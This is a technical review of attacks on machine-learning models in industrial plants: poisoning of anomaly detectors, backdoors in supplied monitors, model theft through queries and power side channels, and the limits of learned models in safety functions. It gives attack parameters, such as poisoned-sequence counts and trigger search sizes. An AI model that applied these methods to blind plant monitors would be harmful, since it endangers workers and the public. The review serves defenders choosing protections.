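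These detectors monitored only three or four signals each. The team had to recreate the attacks on normal data because the SWaT recording doesn't include the true levels that the forged ones replaced. On artificial signals, many successful attacks needed several times more poisoned data than the original training set contained, which would take a long time to feed into a plant.

Recorded data doesn't change in response to false readings, so the team also poisoned a detector on a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman chemical process. In the simulation, the controllers responded to every false reading and changed the other signals, which could set off the detector or shut the plant down too early. To avoid this, the team trained two more models, one to predict the plant's response and one to predict a shutdown. With these models, four to 11 poisoned sequences were enough for each of four attacks.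 Three of the attacks then raised no alarms, and the fourth raised alarms only shortly before the shutdown, too late to help.

This shows that gradual poisoning is still possible with feedback, but much harder to prepare. One of the shutdown models used 19,537 simulated trials. An attacker would need an accurate simulator of the plant, since even a few failed trials on the real equipment would probably reveal the attack.

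The poisoning also depended on the attacker's knowledge of the detector. It failed in all 70 configurations tested when the defender used a different kind of neural network. It worked more often when the detector had the same design but was trained with a different algorithm. The paper reports that 13 of 32 successful cases (40%) carried over to one other algorithm and nine (28%) to another. However, its results table shows only 16 successful cases, which would make the rates 81% and 56%.

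### An attack mistaken for normal running

Ozbek and colleagues, in August 2026, studied corruption that requires far less skill. They trained 11 detectors on normal SWaT data and corrupted that data in three ways:

- adding attack samples chosen at random, as if nobody had labelled them
- adding the attack samples closest to the average normal sample
- adding random noise to some of the normal samples

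The added or altered data equaled 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the normal training data. The table gives results for eight of the detectors. The last column shows the largest loss across all 12 combinations of method and amount.

| Detector | What makes a sample suspicious | F1, clean training | Attack samples missed, clean training | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | The network reproduces the sequence badly | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
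| Local outlier factor | It lies in a sparser region than its 20 nearest neighbours | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
| Autoencoder | The network reproduces the sample badly | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | The fifth-closest training sample is far away | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
| Support vector machine | It lies outside a learned boundary | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis | It doesn't fit the main ways in which readings vary together | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
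| Histogram score | Its individual readings are rare | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 |
| Isolation forest | A few random splits separate it from the rest | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |

Random attack samples did the most damage. When they made up just 1% of the training data, the F1 score of the local outlier factor fell from 0.876 to 0.398 and that of the LSTM autoencoder from 0.881 to 0.440. The score of principal component analysis never fell by more than 0.045. The detectors probably differ because some rely more on individual training samples. The local outlier factor compares each new sample with its nearest neighbours, so five similar attack samples among 50,000 are enough for it to classify an attack as normal. Principal component analysis uses the main patterns in the whole dataset, which a few samples barely change.

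The stable detectors were also less sensitive when trained on clean data. Principal component analysis missed 31% of attack samples, and the local outlier factor missed 14%. A plant that chooses a stable detector will miss more attacks in normal operation, in return for protection against a mistake that may never happen.

The test probably overstates the damage to the fragile detectors. The data was split at random, so the added samples come from the same attacks as the test samples and were often recorded within a minute or two of them. For the LSTM autoencoder, they can come from its own test period. The results show that mislabelling an attack can hide that same attack from a detector. It would be less effective at hiding a later attack that looks different.

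The noise had little effect, but it was small and random, with a standard deviation of 15% of each variable's own. Such noise largely averages out during training, while a steady shift in one direction would not. Ozbek and colleagues say their methods are weaker than poisoning optimised against a particular model. They cite work outside industrial control in which Rubinstein and colleagues distorted detectors based on principal component analysis. The stability of principal component analysis against careless labelling may therefore not hold against a skilled attacker.

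### Models trained by several sites

A single plant has few recorded attacks and a narrow range of operating conditions, so operators may want to learn from each other's data without revealing it. In federated learning, each site trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends only the resulting change in parameters, called an update, to a central server. The server combines the updates and returns the new model. Because the server never receives the data, it cannot directly check whether the data is genuine.

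*Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, from September 2026, tested this with ten simulated sites, three of them malicious. The malicious sites added recordings of particular attacks to their normal data. When the server simply averaged the updates, recall on those attacks fell by about a third, from 0.198 to 0.133. Overall F1 barely changed (0.771 before and 0.773 after) because those attacks made up only a small part of the test data, so an operator who checked only F1 would have missed the damage. Even without poisoning, though, the detector missed about four in five samples of these attacks.

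Servers can combine updates more cautiously, for example by taking the median of each parameter. In the study, all the malicious updates still contributed when the server used the median, and recall on the chosen attacks fell by 4.2 to 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 to 8.6 for plain averaging. A poisoned update doesn't stand out because honest plants' updates also differ from one another, reflecting differences in equipment and set points.

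### Why an invariant check needs meters

The study's own defence tests each site's training data against physical invariants before accepting its update. Software finds these invariants in a clean recording. Some link a pump or valve to the flow through it, and others link a tank's level to its inflow and outflow. The server excludes a site if more than 1% of its rows break an invariant. The site can use a cryptographic proof to show that a random sample of rows passes, without revealing any readings.

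Suppose 0.7 litres a second flow into a tank with a floor area of one square metre and 0.2 flow out, so the level rises by 2.5 mm in five seconds. If both pipes have meters, a check can detect a forged reading that shows a rise of only 1 mm, because it doesn't match the measured flows. Without a meter on the outlet, the check can't tell whether the reading is forged, because an outflow of 0.5 litres a second would also produce a 1 mm rise.

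This happened on WADI, where simulated consumers draw water through unmetered connections. The software found seven links between actuators and flows but no reliable tank balance, and the check could recognise only 3 of 14 attacks. On SWaT, the check recognised 12 of 35 attacks with five invariants and 20 with nine. On HAI, whose boiler and turbine don't follow simple water balances, the software found only three weak relations, and the check would have accepted all the forged data.

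The improvement on SWaT needs some caution because the researchers partly fitted the wider set of invariants to the test. They relaxed the criteria for an invariant after seeing that the narrower set missed the ten-hour attack. The share of attack rows in recognised attacks rose from 10% to 82%, but most of that increase comes from this one attack. Without it, the share would be roughly half.

An attacker who knows the invariants can adjust the forged data to satisfy them. With the wider set of invariants, 38 of 60 adjusted batches passed. The adjustment alone reduced the damage by about 55%. Excluding the batches that still failed brought the total reduction to 78% (95% confidence interval 57% to 97%). With the narrower set, excluding batches added no significant benefit.

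Some corrupted data pass the check without any adjustment. Pieces of genuine recordings put in the wrong order break the invariants only at the joins. A malicious site can also submit genuine data for the check and train on something else, because the proof doesn't tie the update to the data. The method therefore works better when a site doesn't know its data are corrupted than when the site itself is dishonest.

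### Hidden triggers in supplied models

A model with a backdoor gives its usual output for an ordinary input *x* and the attacker's chosen output for *x* + δ, where δ is the trigger. For a process monitor, the attacker would usually choose "no alarm". Vendors often train commercial monitors on a customer's process data, so someone at the vendor, or an intruder there, could plant a backdoor.

*Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Walita, Erba and colleagues, 2023) tested five backdoors in autoencoder monitors on 14 BATADAL attacks. Four of the backdoors worked, and the best could conceal attacks completely. The trigger was a combination of actuator states that never occurs in normal operation. The attacker still has to alter the monitor's input during the attack but, unlike in evasion, doesn't need to calculate forged readings that fit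 the state of the process.

A defence that raises an alarm at any combination of actuator states absent from the training data could cause many false alarms. On SWaT, nearly half of the combinations in the test recording were new. Engineers could instead search for the trigger before installation by combining readings from a staged attack with every possible combination of actuator states. SWaT's 26 actuators, with two states each, have about 67 million combinations, which a computer could test in under two hours at 10,000 a second. A trigger in the sensor readings is much harder to find, because even ten possible values for each of 25 sensors give 10²⁵ combinations.

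Ordinary acceptance tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because they don't contain the trigger. In *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jean and Kuniyilh (2026) planted a backdoor in a fault detector for a simulated power network and report that the attack worked when 10% of the training samples carried the trigger. On normal data, F1 fell only from 0.88 to 0.84. A buyer with no clean version for comparison would have no reason to question the lower score. The study is small, and it assumes an attacker with some access to the training process.

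Attacks differ in how much access they require. *TimeGuard* (2026), a defence for forecasting models, describes one attack that requires control only of the training data. Another, *BadTime* (2025), requires control of the whole training process, which *TimeGuard* considers less practical. But when a plant buys a finished model, the supplier has that control. *BadTime* also describes earlier work in which triggers in a pretrained time-series classifier carried over to new tasks, so further training on a plant's own clean data may not remove them.

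Backdoors in forecasting models can affect equipment indirectly. *Mind the Intention* (2026) studies attacks on forecasts used to run power distribution networks. These attacks aim to disrupt the network, not just make the forecast inaccurate.

### Choosing defences for each route

No single defence covers all five routes.

| Route | Signed records | Fixed reference set | Invariant check |
|---|---|---|---|
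| Altered historian records | Reveal changes made after signing | Shows whether the new model performs worse | Finds values that contradict metered flows |
| Attack labelled normal | No help, because the records are genuine | Helps if it contains a similar attack | Finds attacks that break a metered relation |
| False readings during retraining | No help if the sensor itself is lying | Limits the total shift | Helps if the attacker cannot forge the related readings |
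| Data from another site | Show who sent the data, not whether they are true | Lets the server discount unusual updates | Helps within the limits of that site's meters |
| Backdoor in a supplied model | Show that the file is the one the supplier signed | No help unless it contains the trigger | No help, because the plant has no training data to check |

A fixed reference set, which is trusted data that engineers keep out of every retraining, can stop gradual poisoning because it doesn't change when the model is retrained. If engineers reject any version that accepts levels more than 5% above the original limit, the attacker in the earlier example raises the limit by a total of 4% over two rounds and fails on the third. The rule would also reject a genuine change of more than 5%, so someone would have to investigate before raising the limit.

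The reference set should include staged attacks, with a separate score for each. Ozbek and colleagues kept such a set clean and used it to choose alarm thresholds. A plant with the same data would have seen the local outlier factor's performance collapse before installing the detector. Separate scores are necessary because a poisoned model can have a normal F1, as one did in the federated study.

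A reference set can also protect shared training. In FLTrust, the server computes its own update from clean data and gives less weight to site updates that point in a different direction. This limited the loss of recall on the chosen attacks to between 1.4 and 2.0 points, the best result among the methods that let several sites contribute. But the ten "sites" were periods from a single plant's recording, so one reference set suited them all. Real plants differ more, and the server might give less weight to an honest site because its equipment is unusual.

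Whether a robust detector is worth its lower sensitivity depends on how likely the training data are to be corrupted. With clean data, the local outlier factor's F1 is 0.063 higher than that of principal component analysis, the more robust detector. With 1% of random attack samples in the training data, it is at least 0.37 lower. On average, principal component analysis is better if the chance of such contamination is above about 15%. The chance is probably lower for a carefully checked archive, which favours the local outlier factor. The 15% figure is based on a test that probably exaggerates the damage.

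Plants can also make an existing detector harder to poison. Kravchik and colleagues found that lowering the alarm threshold helped, and on SWaT they could cut it from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms. They also ran two detectors side by side, one using two readings at a time and the other 22. To hide a false reading equal to half the signal's range, an attacker needed eight poisoned sequences against the short detector, five against the long one and 62 against both. This result comes from artificial signals, so it needs confirmation on plant data.

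Backdoors need different measures. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026), which concerns learned intrusion detectors, notes that backdoor detection has theoretical limits. Its alternatives include filtering out inputs that contain a trigger, editing suspicious parameters and making the training process more robust. A plant can also train its own model from records it trusts, or require a check that doesn't depend on the supplied model.

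If poisoning succeeds, engineers need clean data from before it began. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* cites a report by Dragos, an industrial security company, that ransomware groups spent an average of 42 days inside operational networks. A plant that keeps only its last month of training data and its latest model could have no copy from before the intrusion.

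## What can be stolen from an industrial model?

An attacker may want an approximate working copy of a model, its exact parameters, or facts about the plant from the training data, such as recipes, throughput and operating limits. The approximate copy is usually the easiest to get from outside. Exact parameters are hard to recover without the model's file. Facts about the plant can leak through the file or the model's outputs, but researchers have barely studied such leaks in industrial models.

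A vendor loses most if a competitor gets a working copy of the model, and a manufacturer loses most if the model reveals a recipe. The main danger to the process is that an attacker could use a copy to prepare another attack.

### Queries, files and devices

An attacker can send inputs to a model and train a copy on its outputs. Someone who can read the files on an engineering station, a backup drive or a vendor's cloud server can take the model itself without training a copy. An attacker who holds a device that runs the model can measure side channels, which are physical traces of the computation. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) lists power use, electromagnetic emissions and timing among them.

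Few studies of model theft concern control systems. Kim and colleagues reviewed 46 studies of attacks on industrial AI. Of these, 11 deal with extraction, and only four of those clearly involve a specific industrial use (one on soft sensors, one on process monitoring and two on power grids). In one of the grid studies, researchers imitated a conventional physics-based program, so ordinary software can be copied this way too. Most figures on how hard theft is come from other fields, especially image recognition.

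### What fidelity measures

The usual measure of a copy is its fidelity, the share of test inputs on which the copy and the original give the same answer:

fidelity = (number of inputs with *f*_copy(*x*) = *f*_original(*x*)) / (number of inputs tested).

*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model theft, describes this as the copy's accuracy when the original's answers count as correct. Repeating one of the original's mistakes therefore counts as a correct answer. This measure is useful to an attacker, who wants to know which attacks the original misses.

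Fidelity, like accuracy, can mislead when alarms are rare, because a copy that never raises an alarm still scores highly. Researchers should therefore report agreement separately for samples on which the original raises an alarm.

Two copies with the same fidelity can also behave differently. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) built sets of almost equally good copies of models for tabular data, medical images and text. Despite similar fidelity, the copies varied significantly on other measures, because more than one copy can fit the original's answers to a limited set of queries.

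### Copies of 14 process monitors

The most relevant measurements come from Ghosh and colleagues, who copied the 14 detectors they also attacked directly. They tried up to three neural networks on each detector, starting with the smallest, and stopped once fidelity passed 0.95. The smallest network, with two hidden layers, was enough for nine detectors, with fidelity of 0.983 to 0.998.

The best copies of the other five detectors reached only 0.76 to 0.90. Four of the five used BATADAL data, which has 4,178 samples compared with 449,920 for SWaT, so a shortage of examples may explain part of the difference. The fifth was a decision tree trained on SWaT.

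A real attacker would probably do worse, because the copies were trained on the same public recordings as the detectors. The paper also doesn't report how many detector outputs each copy needed. Some of the scores are hard to reconcile. The LSTM autoencoder and its copy supposedly agreed on 99.0% of samples, but the original's recall was 0.80 and the copy's was 0.63. Since attacks made up 12% of the samples, that gap alone would require disagreement on about 2%, so the scores must come from different data.

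The copying method first estimates how many readings the detector examines at a time. If a detector uses windows of *L* readings, starts a new window every *S* readings and receives *N* readings without padding, it gives

*M* = (*N* − *L*)/*S* + 1

answers. For example, 57 answers to 60 readings, with a new window at every reading, mean that each window has four readings. A monitor that reports one alarm per event, instead of one answer per window, would hide this relation.

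An intruder who can read both the sensor values and the monitor's outputs can collect one training example a second without sending any queries. Dragos reported an average stay of 42 days for ransomware groups, which is long enough to collect about 3.6 million examples. Almost all of these would be normal, so they would show little about which readings trigger an alarm.

### Recovering exact parameters

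A simple model can reveal its parameters through its answers. A linear soft sensor with *n* inputs computes

*ŷ* = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ,

which has *n* + 1 unknown parameters. If the answers are exact, *n* + 1 well-chosen queries determine them all, so a sensor with 12 inputs needs only 13. Neural networks are much harder. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, note that query methods for recovering exact parameters work on relatively small or simple networks that calculate with high precision, typically 64 bits.

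In their own study, Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attacker who measures a device's power use. The attacker guesses a parameter, predicts how that value would affect power use, and compares the prediction with recordings of many runs, called traces. This method is well known from attacks on encryption keys. The simulation assumed ideal conditions, with no measurement noise.

| Target | Traces needed without noise |
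|---|---|
| Key of the AES cipher | Fewer than 10 |
| Working copy of an 8-layer network | 5,000 |
| Working copy of an 11-layer network | 20,000 |
| Working copy of a 21-layer network | More than 200,000 |

Exact parameters were even harder to recover, and could require more than 150,000 traces even for simple networks. One reason is that different parameters can leave the same trace when their results round to the same number. In 16-bit arithmetic, for example, the numbers just above 8 are about 0.0078 apart, so adding either 0.001 or 0.003 to 8 gives 8.

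With a realistic amount of noise, extracting even the first layer took more than ten million traces. A classifier that runs ten times a second would take nearly 12 days to produce that many. An attacker would struggle to keep measuring equipment on a working controller for that long, but could measure a stolen or discarded one for as long as necessary.

*Guess My Weight* (2026) presents an attack that builds templates of how known values affect the measurements and uses them to look for the exact value of a 32-bit parameter. Recovering one parameter is far from recovering a whole network. The small models inside PLCs might be easier targets than the networks in the table. Qaiss and colleagues found that difficulty depended much more on the number of layers than on the number of parameters, although their simulations didn't include a PLC model.

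### Recipes and limits inside a model

Some model files contain readable plant data. Nearest-neighbour and local outlier factor detectors compare new data with their training samples, so their files normally include those samples. A support vector machine keeps only the samples that define its boundary. An autoencoder keeps no samples, but its file often comes with constants for scaling each input. If those constants are the lowest and highest training values, a thief can read the plant's peak recorded throughput, say 420 cubic metres an hour, directly from the maximum for flow.

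A model's answers can also reveal limits. Suppose a monitor accepts tank levels up to some unknown value between 0 and 1,000 mm. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the remaining range, so ten answers locate the limit to within 1 mm. Some of these queries would raise alarms on a live monitor, but an attacker with a copy could run them unnoticed. An attacker could similarly search a copied quality model for the settings that give the best predicted product. Those settings may be close to the plant's recipe.

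These examples follow from how the models work, not from tests on plants. The nearest published evidence concerns membership inference, in which an attacker who has a particular record tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. Kim and colleagues describe such an attack on industrial process-monitoring models shared through a query interface. The attack could confirm a recipe that a competitor already suspected, but recovering an unknown recipe is harder. Their descriptions of the 11 extraction studies don't mention anyone recovering one.

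### Preparing other attacks on a copy

A copy of the model lets an attacker test forged readings in private. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that the original's access controls and usage limits don't apply to the copy. Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *FlowGuard*, consider this threat for network detectors in energy systems. Their attacker sees only the detector's output, "attack" or "benign", trains a copy on those answers, and uses it to design traffic that the original will accept.

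Forgeries designed on a high-fidelity copy don't always fool the original model. Ghosh and colleagues' copy of a random forest had a fidelity of 0.983, but forgeries designed on it reduced the original's recall only from 0.98 to between 0.71 and 0.79. Forgeries developed by querying the original reduced it to zero. The comparison is imperfect because the two methods changed the readings by different amounts, but raising the limit on changes to attack samples a hundredfold didn't make the copy-based forgeries much better at hiding attacks.

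Forgeries designed to fool one detector may also fool another. Ghosh and colleagues measured the share that do, which they call the transfer rate, for four pairs of detectors. In the table, "windows" means that a detector examines four readings at a time.

| Forgeries designed against | Tested on | Transfer rate, designed on a copy | Transfer rate, designed by querying |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-based network, windows | Random forest, windows | 0.51 | 0.90 |
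| Nearest neighbours, windows | Decision tree, windows | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Decision tree, windows | Nearest neighbours, windows | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Decision tree, windows | Convolutional network, single readings | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Transfer was much lower for the pair that treated time differently. This suggests that a copy is less useful if the attacker gets the window length wrong, and that a plant might benefit from running two monitors with different windows. But this is only one pair, and its transfer rate matches the share of attack samples, so the forgeries may still have hidden every attack. A plant shouldn't rely on different windows for protection until someone has measured the hidden attacks separately.

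Evasion tests by Zizzo and colleagues and by Erba and colleagues showed that an attacker who has the training data, or even just intercepted normal readings, may not need to steal the model to evade it.

### Value at the controller, the historian and the cloud

No study seems to have compared the value of theft at different places in a plant, so the table is based on what each place normally holds.

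| Place | What a thief gets | Main use | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller or edge device | One small model and its scaling constants | Preparing evasion of that model | Access to the device |
| Historian and engineering station | Years of plant data, and often the model files | Reading recipes and limits directly, or training a substitute | Access to the site network |
| Vendor cloud | Models, and perhaps data, from several customers | Preparing attacks on several plants, or commercial copying | The vendor's security |

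The historian is probably the most valuable target for an attacker interested in one plant, because its records contain more information about the process than any model trained on them. The cloud is more useful to an attacker who wants to reach many plants that use similar models. A controller's model has less commercial value, but if its output triggers a pump or valve, an attacker could use a copy to find readings that cause the wrong action.

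### Protections and what they cost

Encrypting model files and backups protects them if someone copies a disk. It adds little delay if the device decrypts the model once at start-up. But the device must hold the decrypted model while it runs, so encryption doesn't stop an intruder who controls the device or measures its power use from stealing the model. Encryption also complicates maintenance, because a technician who replaces a failed controller at night needs the key. Restricting who can read the files is easier and also protects against ordinary copying, if the same limits apply to old versions and discarded devices.

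Query limits slow the copying of a model. At 1,000 queries a day, collecting 100,000 answers takes 100 days. An attacker can try to get around this by using many accounts. Schwarzer and colleagues tested a defence called PRADA, which looks for unusual patterns in each client's queries. It detected 83% to 84% of the copying queries when they came from one client, but none when the same number of queries came from 100 clients.

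That result is less surprising given that the test used 200 queries, or two per client. A serious attempt to copy the model would probably need far more. A plant can also restrict queries to a few listed computers, which makes it hard to create 100 false identities.

FlowGuard, the defence that Schwarzer and colleagues propose, checks how closely each query resembles genuine data. It detected at least 96.5% of the copying queries in both settings, but also rejected 17% of genuine ones. The test used a public collection of small photographs, not network traffic. The method may not suit intrusion detection, because a filter that rejects unusual queries could also keep a new kind of attack from reaching the detector.

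Less detailed answers make a model harder to copy, but not impossible. Suppose a linear soft sensor rounds its purity estimate to the nearest 0.1, and an attacker raises one input by 10 units. The answers before and after the change can each be off by up to 0.05, so the attacker's estimate of that input's coefficient can be off by up to 0.01. Raising the input by 100 units cuts the possible error to 0.001. Inside a control loop, the same rounding would make the command change in steps. Engineers can avoid this by giving the controller the unrounded value and outside users the rounded one.

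Watermarking hides a pattern in a model so that its owner can recognise a copy later. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) calls it a reactive measure, which helps a vendor in a dispute but doesn't stop an attacker from practising attacks on the copy. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) warns that watermarking and methods that disguise a model can add unacceptable delay in safety-critical systems. Its example is self-driving vehicles, but a fast control loop has a similar constraint.

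If a plant hosts a model on site, attackers can't steal it from the vendor's cloud, and the plant can keep queries off the internet. But the plant must secure and update the server itself, and the vendor may find it harder to notice when the model needs retraining. If the vendor connects remotely to maintain the model or keeps a copy for support, some of the original risk remains unless the contract limits it.

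## Can a learned model be trusted with a safety function?

No accepted method can yet show that a complex learned model is reliable enough to replace the fixed logic in a demanding safety function. Models can still support such functions by finding faults in the safety equipment or by shutting the process down earlier than the fixed logic would.

### What a safety function has to achieve

A safety function consists of a sensor, logic and a final element. In a chemical reactor, for example, a transmitter measures the pressure, a safety controller compares it with a limit, and a valve shuts off the feed if the pressure is too high. The function fails if any of the three parts fails. A safety instrumented system (SIS) can run many safety functions, and engineers assign a safety integrity level (SIL) to each one, not to the system as a whole.

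The table shows the four levels from IEC 61508, the general international standard in this field, as given in Lundteigen's *Functional Safety* (2026). Each level is a range for the average probability that a function fails when needed. The ranges apply to functions needed less than once a year. The next part explains the last column.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Tests without a failure needed to support the upper limit |
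|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 29,956 |

If the pressure would exceed the limit once a year and the function fails on 0.5% of demands (SIL 2), it leaves the reactor unprotected once in 200 years on average. For functions that the plant uses more often, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead. SIL 3 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per ten million hours.

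The probability covers only part of what a level requires. Lundteigen explains that it leaves out some types of failure, so a higher level also brings stricter rules for hardware, software, tools and procedures. She cites a safety manual from the control system supplier ABB that forbids loops in Structured Text programs for safety functions. Rules like this keep programs simple enough for engineers to check completely.

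### Three thousand tests without a failure

Suppose a function fails on a share *p* of demands, and the demands are independent. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that *p* is below 0.001, engineers need enough tests that a function with *p* = 0.001 would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

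A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,740 tests. The sensor and valve also account for part of the permitted failure probability. If the logic is allowed only 15% of that probability, it needs about 20,000 tests without a failure.

At one demand a year, 3,000 demands would take 3,000 years, so the tests have to come from a simulator. If each simulated demand takes ten minutes, one computer can finish 3,000 in three weeks, but making the demands realistic is much harder than running them.

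Engineers can trust a rule such as "close the valve above 10 bar" without running 3,000 tests, because they can read it and test it just below and just above the limit. A neural network has no such rule to read, so trust in it has to depend much more on test results.

Retraining also resets the count of passed tests, so a model that fails test 2,500 and gets extra training starts again from zero. In conventional safety software, engineers can usually check the protection against each hazard separately. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety systems that the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces unchanged, warns that hazards can't be separated this way in a learned model. Training data added for one hazard can change the model's response to another.

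### When the tests don't represent the plant

TR 5469 describes statistical testing of models and points out its key assumption, which is that the test data are similar enough to the data in production. Suppose the model fails on a share *p* of the kinds of demand that the tests cover. If a share *s* of real demands is of other kinds, and the model fails on a share *f* of those, the true failure probability is

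(1 − *s*)*p* + *sf*.

With *p* = 0.001, *s* = 0.01 and *f* = 0.5, the result is about 0.006. At these values, one unfamiliar demand in a hundred moves a model from the edge of SIL 3 to well inside SIL 2.

Selection bias makes this likely because real emergencies are rare, and engineers can simulate only those they have thought of. The technical report suggests starting from the hazard analysis. For each hazard, engineers check that the test set includes it, covers its reasonable variations, and has enough varied examples, and that results stay stable when the inputs change slightly. They may also include more of the rare but severe events than would occur in the plant. They then need to report results by type of event, because the overall failure rate in testing no longer estimates the failure rate in the plant.

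Similar tests provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. If 3,000 simulated demands consist of 30 scenarios with 100 nearly identical runs each, they may provide only about as much evidence as 30 independent tests. Passing all of them would support a failure probability of just under 0.1, which barely meets SIL 1.

Drift can make a good test set obsolete. Suppose deposits in the pipe to a pressure transmitter make its readings rise more slowly than they did in the simulator. A model that learned to recognise a sharp rise might miss the emergency. A fixed limit would still respond, though late, once the reading passed 10 bar.

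An attacker breaks the assumption in a different way, by choosing the input. A model that fails on one test in 10,000 can fail every time if an attacker can produce that kind of input at will. Ghosh and colleagues' forged readings had roughly this effect on most of the process monitors they tested. Forged readings can defeat a fixed limit too, but the attacker has to keep the reported pressure below the limit while the real pressure rises. A much smaller change may be enough to defeat a model. TR 5469 adds that the likelihood of such attacks depends heavily on the components around the model, such as its sensors and the software that prepares its inputs.

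### Attacks on safety systems

In 2017, intruders loaded malware onto the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The security company FireEye described the malware that December and named it TRITON. Some controllers detected an internal error and shut down part of the process, which exposed the intrusion. The malware could have let the intruders change or disable the safety logic, though nobody has publicly established what they planned to do. No learned model was involved, but the case shows that skilled attackers are willing to target the last automatic protection in a plant, so designers can't assume that a learned model in that role would face only accidental errors.

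Spirito, Gomez and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous System Subversion Tactics*, studied attacks on models for advanced and small modular reactors. Designers want these reactors to be able to run remotely or autonomously. A model would classify the reactor's state, for example as the loss of a coolant pump, and the control system would use the answer to choose a response, such as a shutdown. The Idaho National Laboratory study, carried out with two universities, started from six scenarios:

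- poisoning a model that runs on a reprogrammable chip
- hiding a trojan in a classifier
- planting a backdoor in the environment where engineers train models
- evading an access-control system with misleading inputs
- an insider working out how a model behaves from its outputs
- making a video surveillance model perform a different task

Both university teams produced working attacks, including some that made a model misclassify changes in the reactor's state. They worked with simulated plants and a laboratory testbed, so the results don't show how hard it would be to gain access to such a model in a real reactor. The scenarios with access control and video surveillance concern site security rather than reactor safety.

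Spirito and colleagues recommend that regulators add attacks on models to their incident databases and oversee how developers design, validate and install models. This advice fits the evidence well, because in three of the six scenarios the model is corrupted before it enters service.

### What IEC 61508 says about AI

People who work with IEC 61508 differ on how strictly it restricts AI. Lundteigen writes that the current edition, from 2010, does not permit AI. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an undated blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, reports that part 3 of the standard, which covers software, rates AI as "not recommended" above SIL 1 and is neutral at SIL 1.

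The entry behind that rating is narrower than either summary suggests. It appears in a table of software design techniques as "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", so it concerns AI that helps a system deal with faults and does not specifically address a neural network that decides when to close a valve. "Not recommended" is also weaker than a ban, because a developer can still use the technique after justifying it in the safety plan and getting the assessor's agreement.

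Lundteigen bases her stricter reading on properties that the standard calls for in all safety software. She names four that are hard to achieve with AI: a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour. A trained model has no explicit specification apart from its training data, and engineers can't review it line by line. This is a better argument against learned safety logic than the table entry, which is under review according to TR 5469. The argument would still apply if a new edition removed the entry.

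CISA and its partner agencies count ladder logic, a common way to program PLCs, and some conventional safety systems as AI that doesn't use machine learning. Their advice against letting AI such as language models make safety decisions can hardly apply to ladder logic or conventional safety systems. A plant policy meant only for learned models should therefore say "learned model" rather than "AI".

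### How TR 5469 classifies uses of AI

TR 5469 classifies each use of AI by its effect on the safety function. It is a technical report, so it informs engineers but sets no requirements. The examples in this table are illustrative.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | A model decides when to close the shut-off valve |
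| A2 | In the safety system, but can't make decisions automatically | A model diagnoses a sticking valve |
| B1 | Helps to develop a function that can make decisions automatically | A model drafts the shutdown logic |
| B2 | Helps with development, with no automatic decisions | A model suggests cases for testers to try |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A learned controller changes how often the plant needs the function |
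| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | A model on a separate computer forecasts energy use |

The report also sorts the technology into three classes. In class I, existing safety standards are sufficient. In class II, the standards leave gaps that engineers can fill with additional requirements and methods. In class III, nobody knows a suitable set of methods. According to the report, deep-learning models will probably fall mostly into class II or III.

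For class III, it lists no known way to reduce the risk enough at levels A1 to C. At level D, any class is acceptable because the AI can't affect the safety function. The model also has to finish learning before it enters service, except at level D, where it can continue to learn while in use.

Most of the difficulty lies in telling class II from class III, which depends on whether good enough methods exist for the particular use. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024), a paper about the report, describes how engineers can verify and validate learned subsystems in safety-critical applications as an open question. Engineers can therefore use the classification to describe a proposal, but not to decide whether their evidence is sufficient.

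ISO and IEC are preparing a more formal document, TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. They registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024. The examples part was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Unlike TR 5469, which leaves out how to control malicious actions, TS 22440 will include general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system.

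### Guidance for nuclear plants

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. According to the paper, an AI system needs more care when its failure would have worse consequences and when it does more without a person. The paper's principles aren't binding requirements, so a developer can't use them as a checklist for getting a model approved.

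Nuclear standards on AI are also at an early stage. IEC's *Nuclear facilities* (2023), a technical report on AI in nuclear control and electrical systems, gives example levels of autonomy and proposes a structure for future AI standards.

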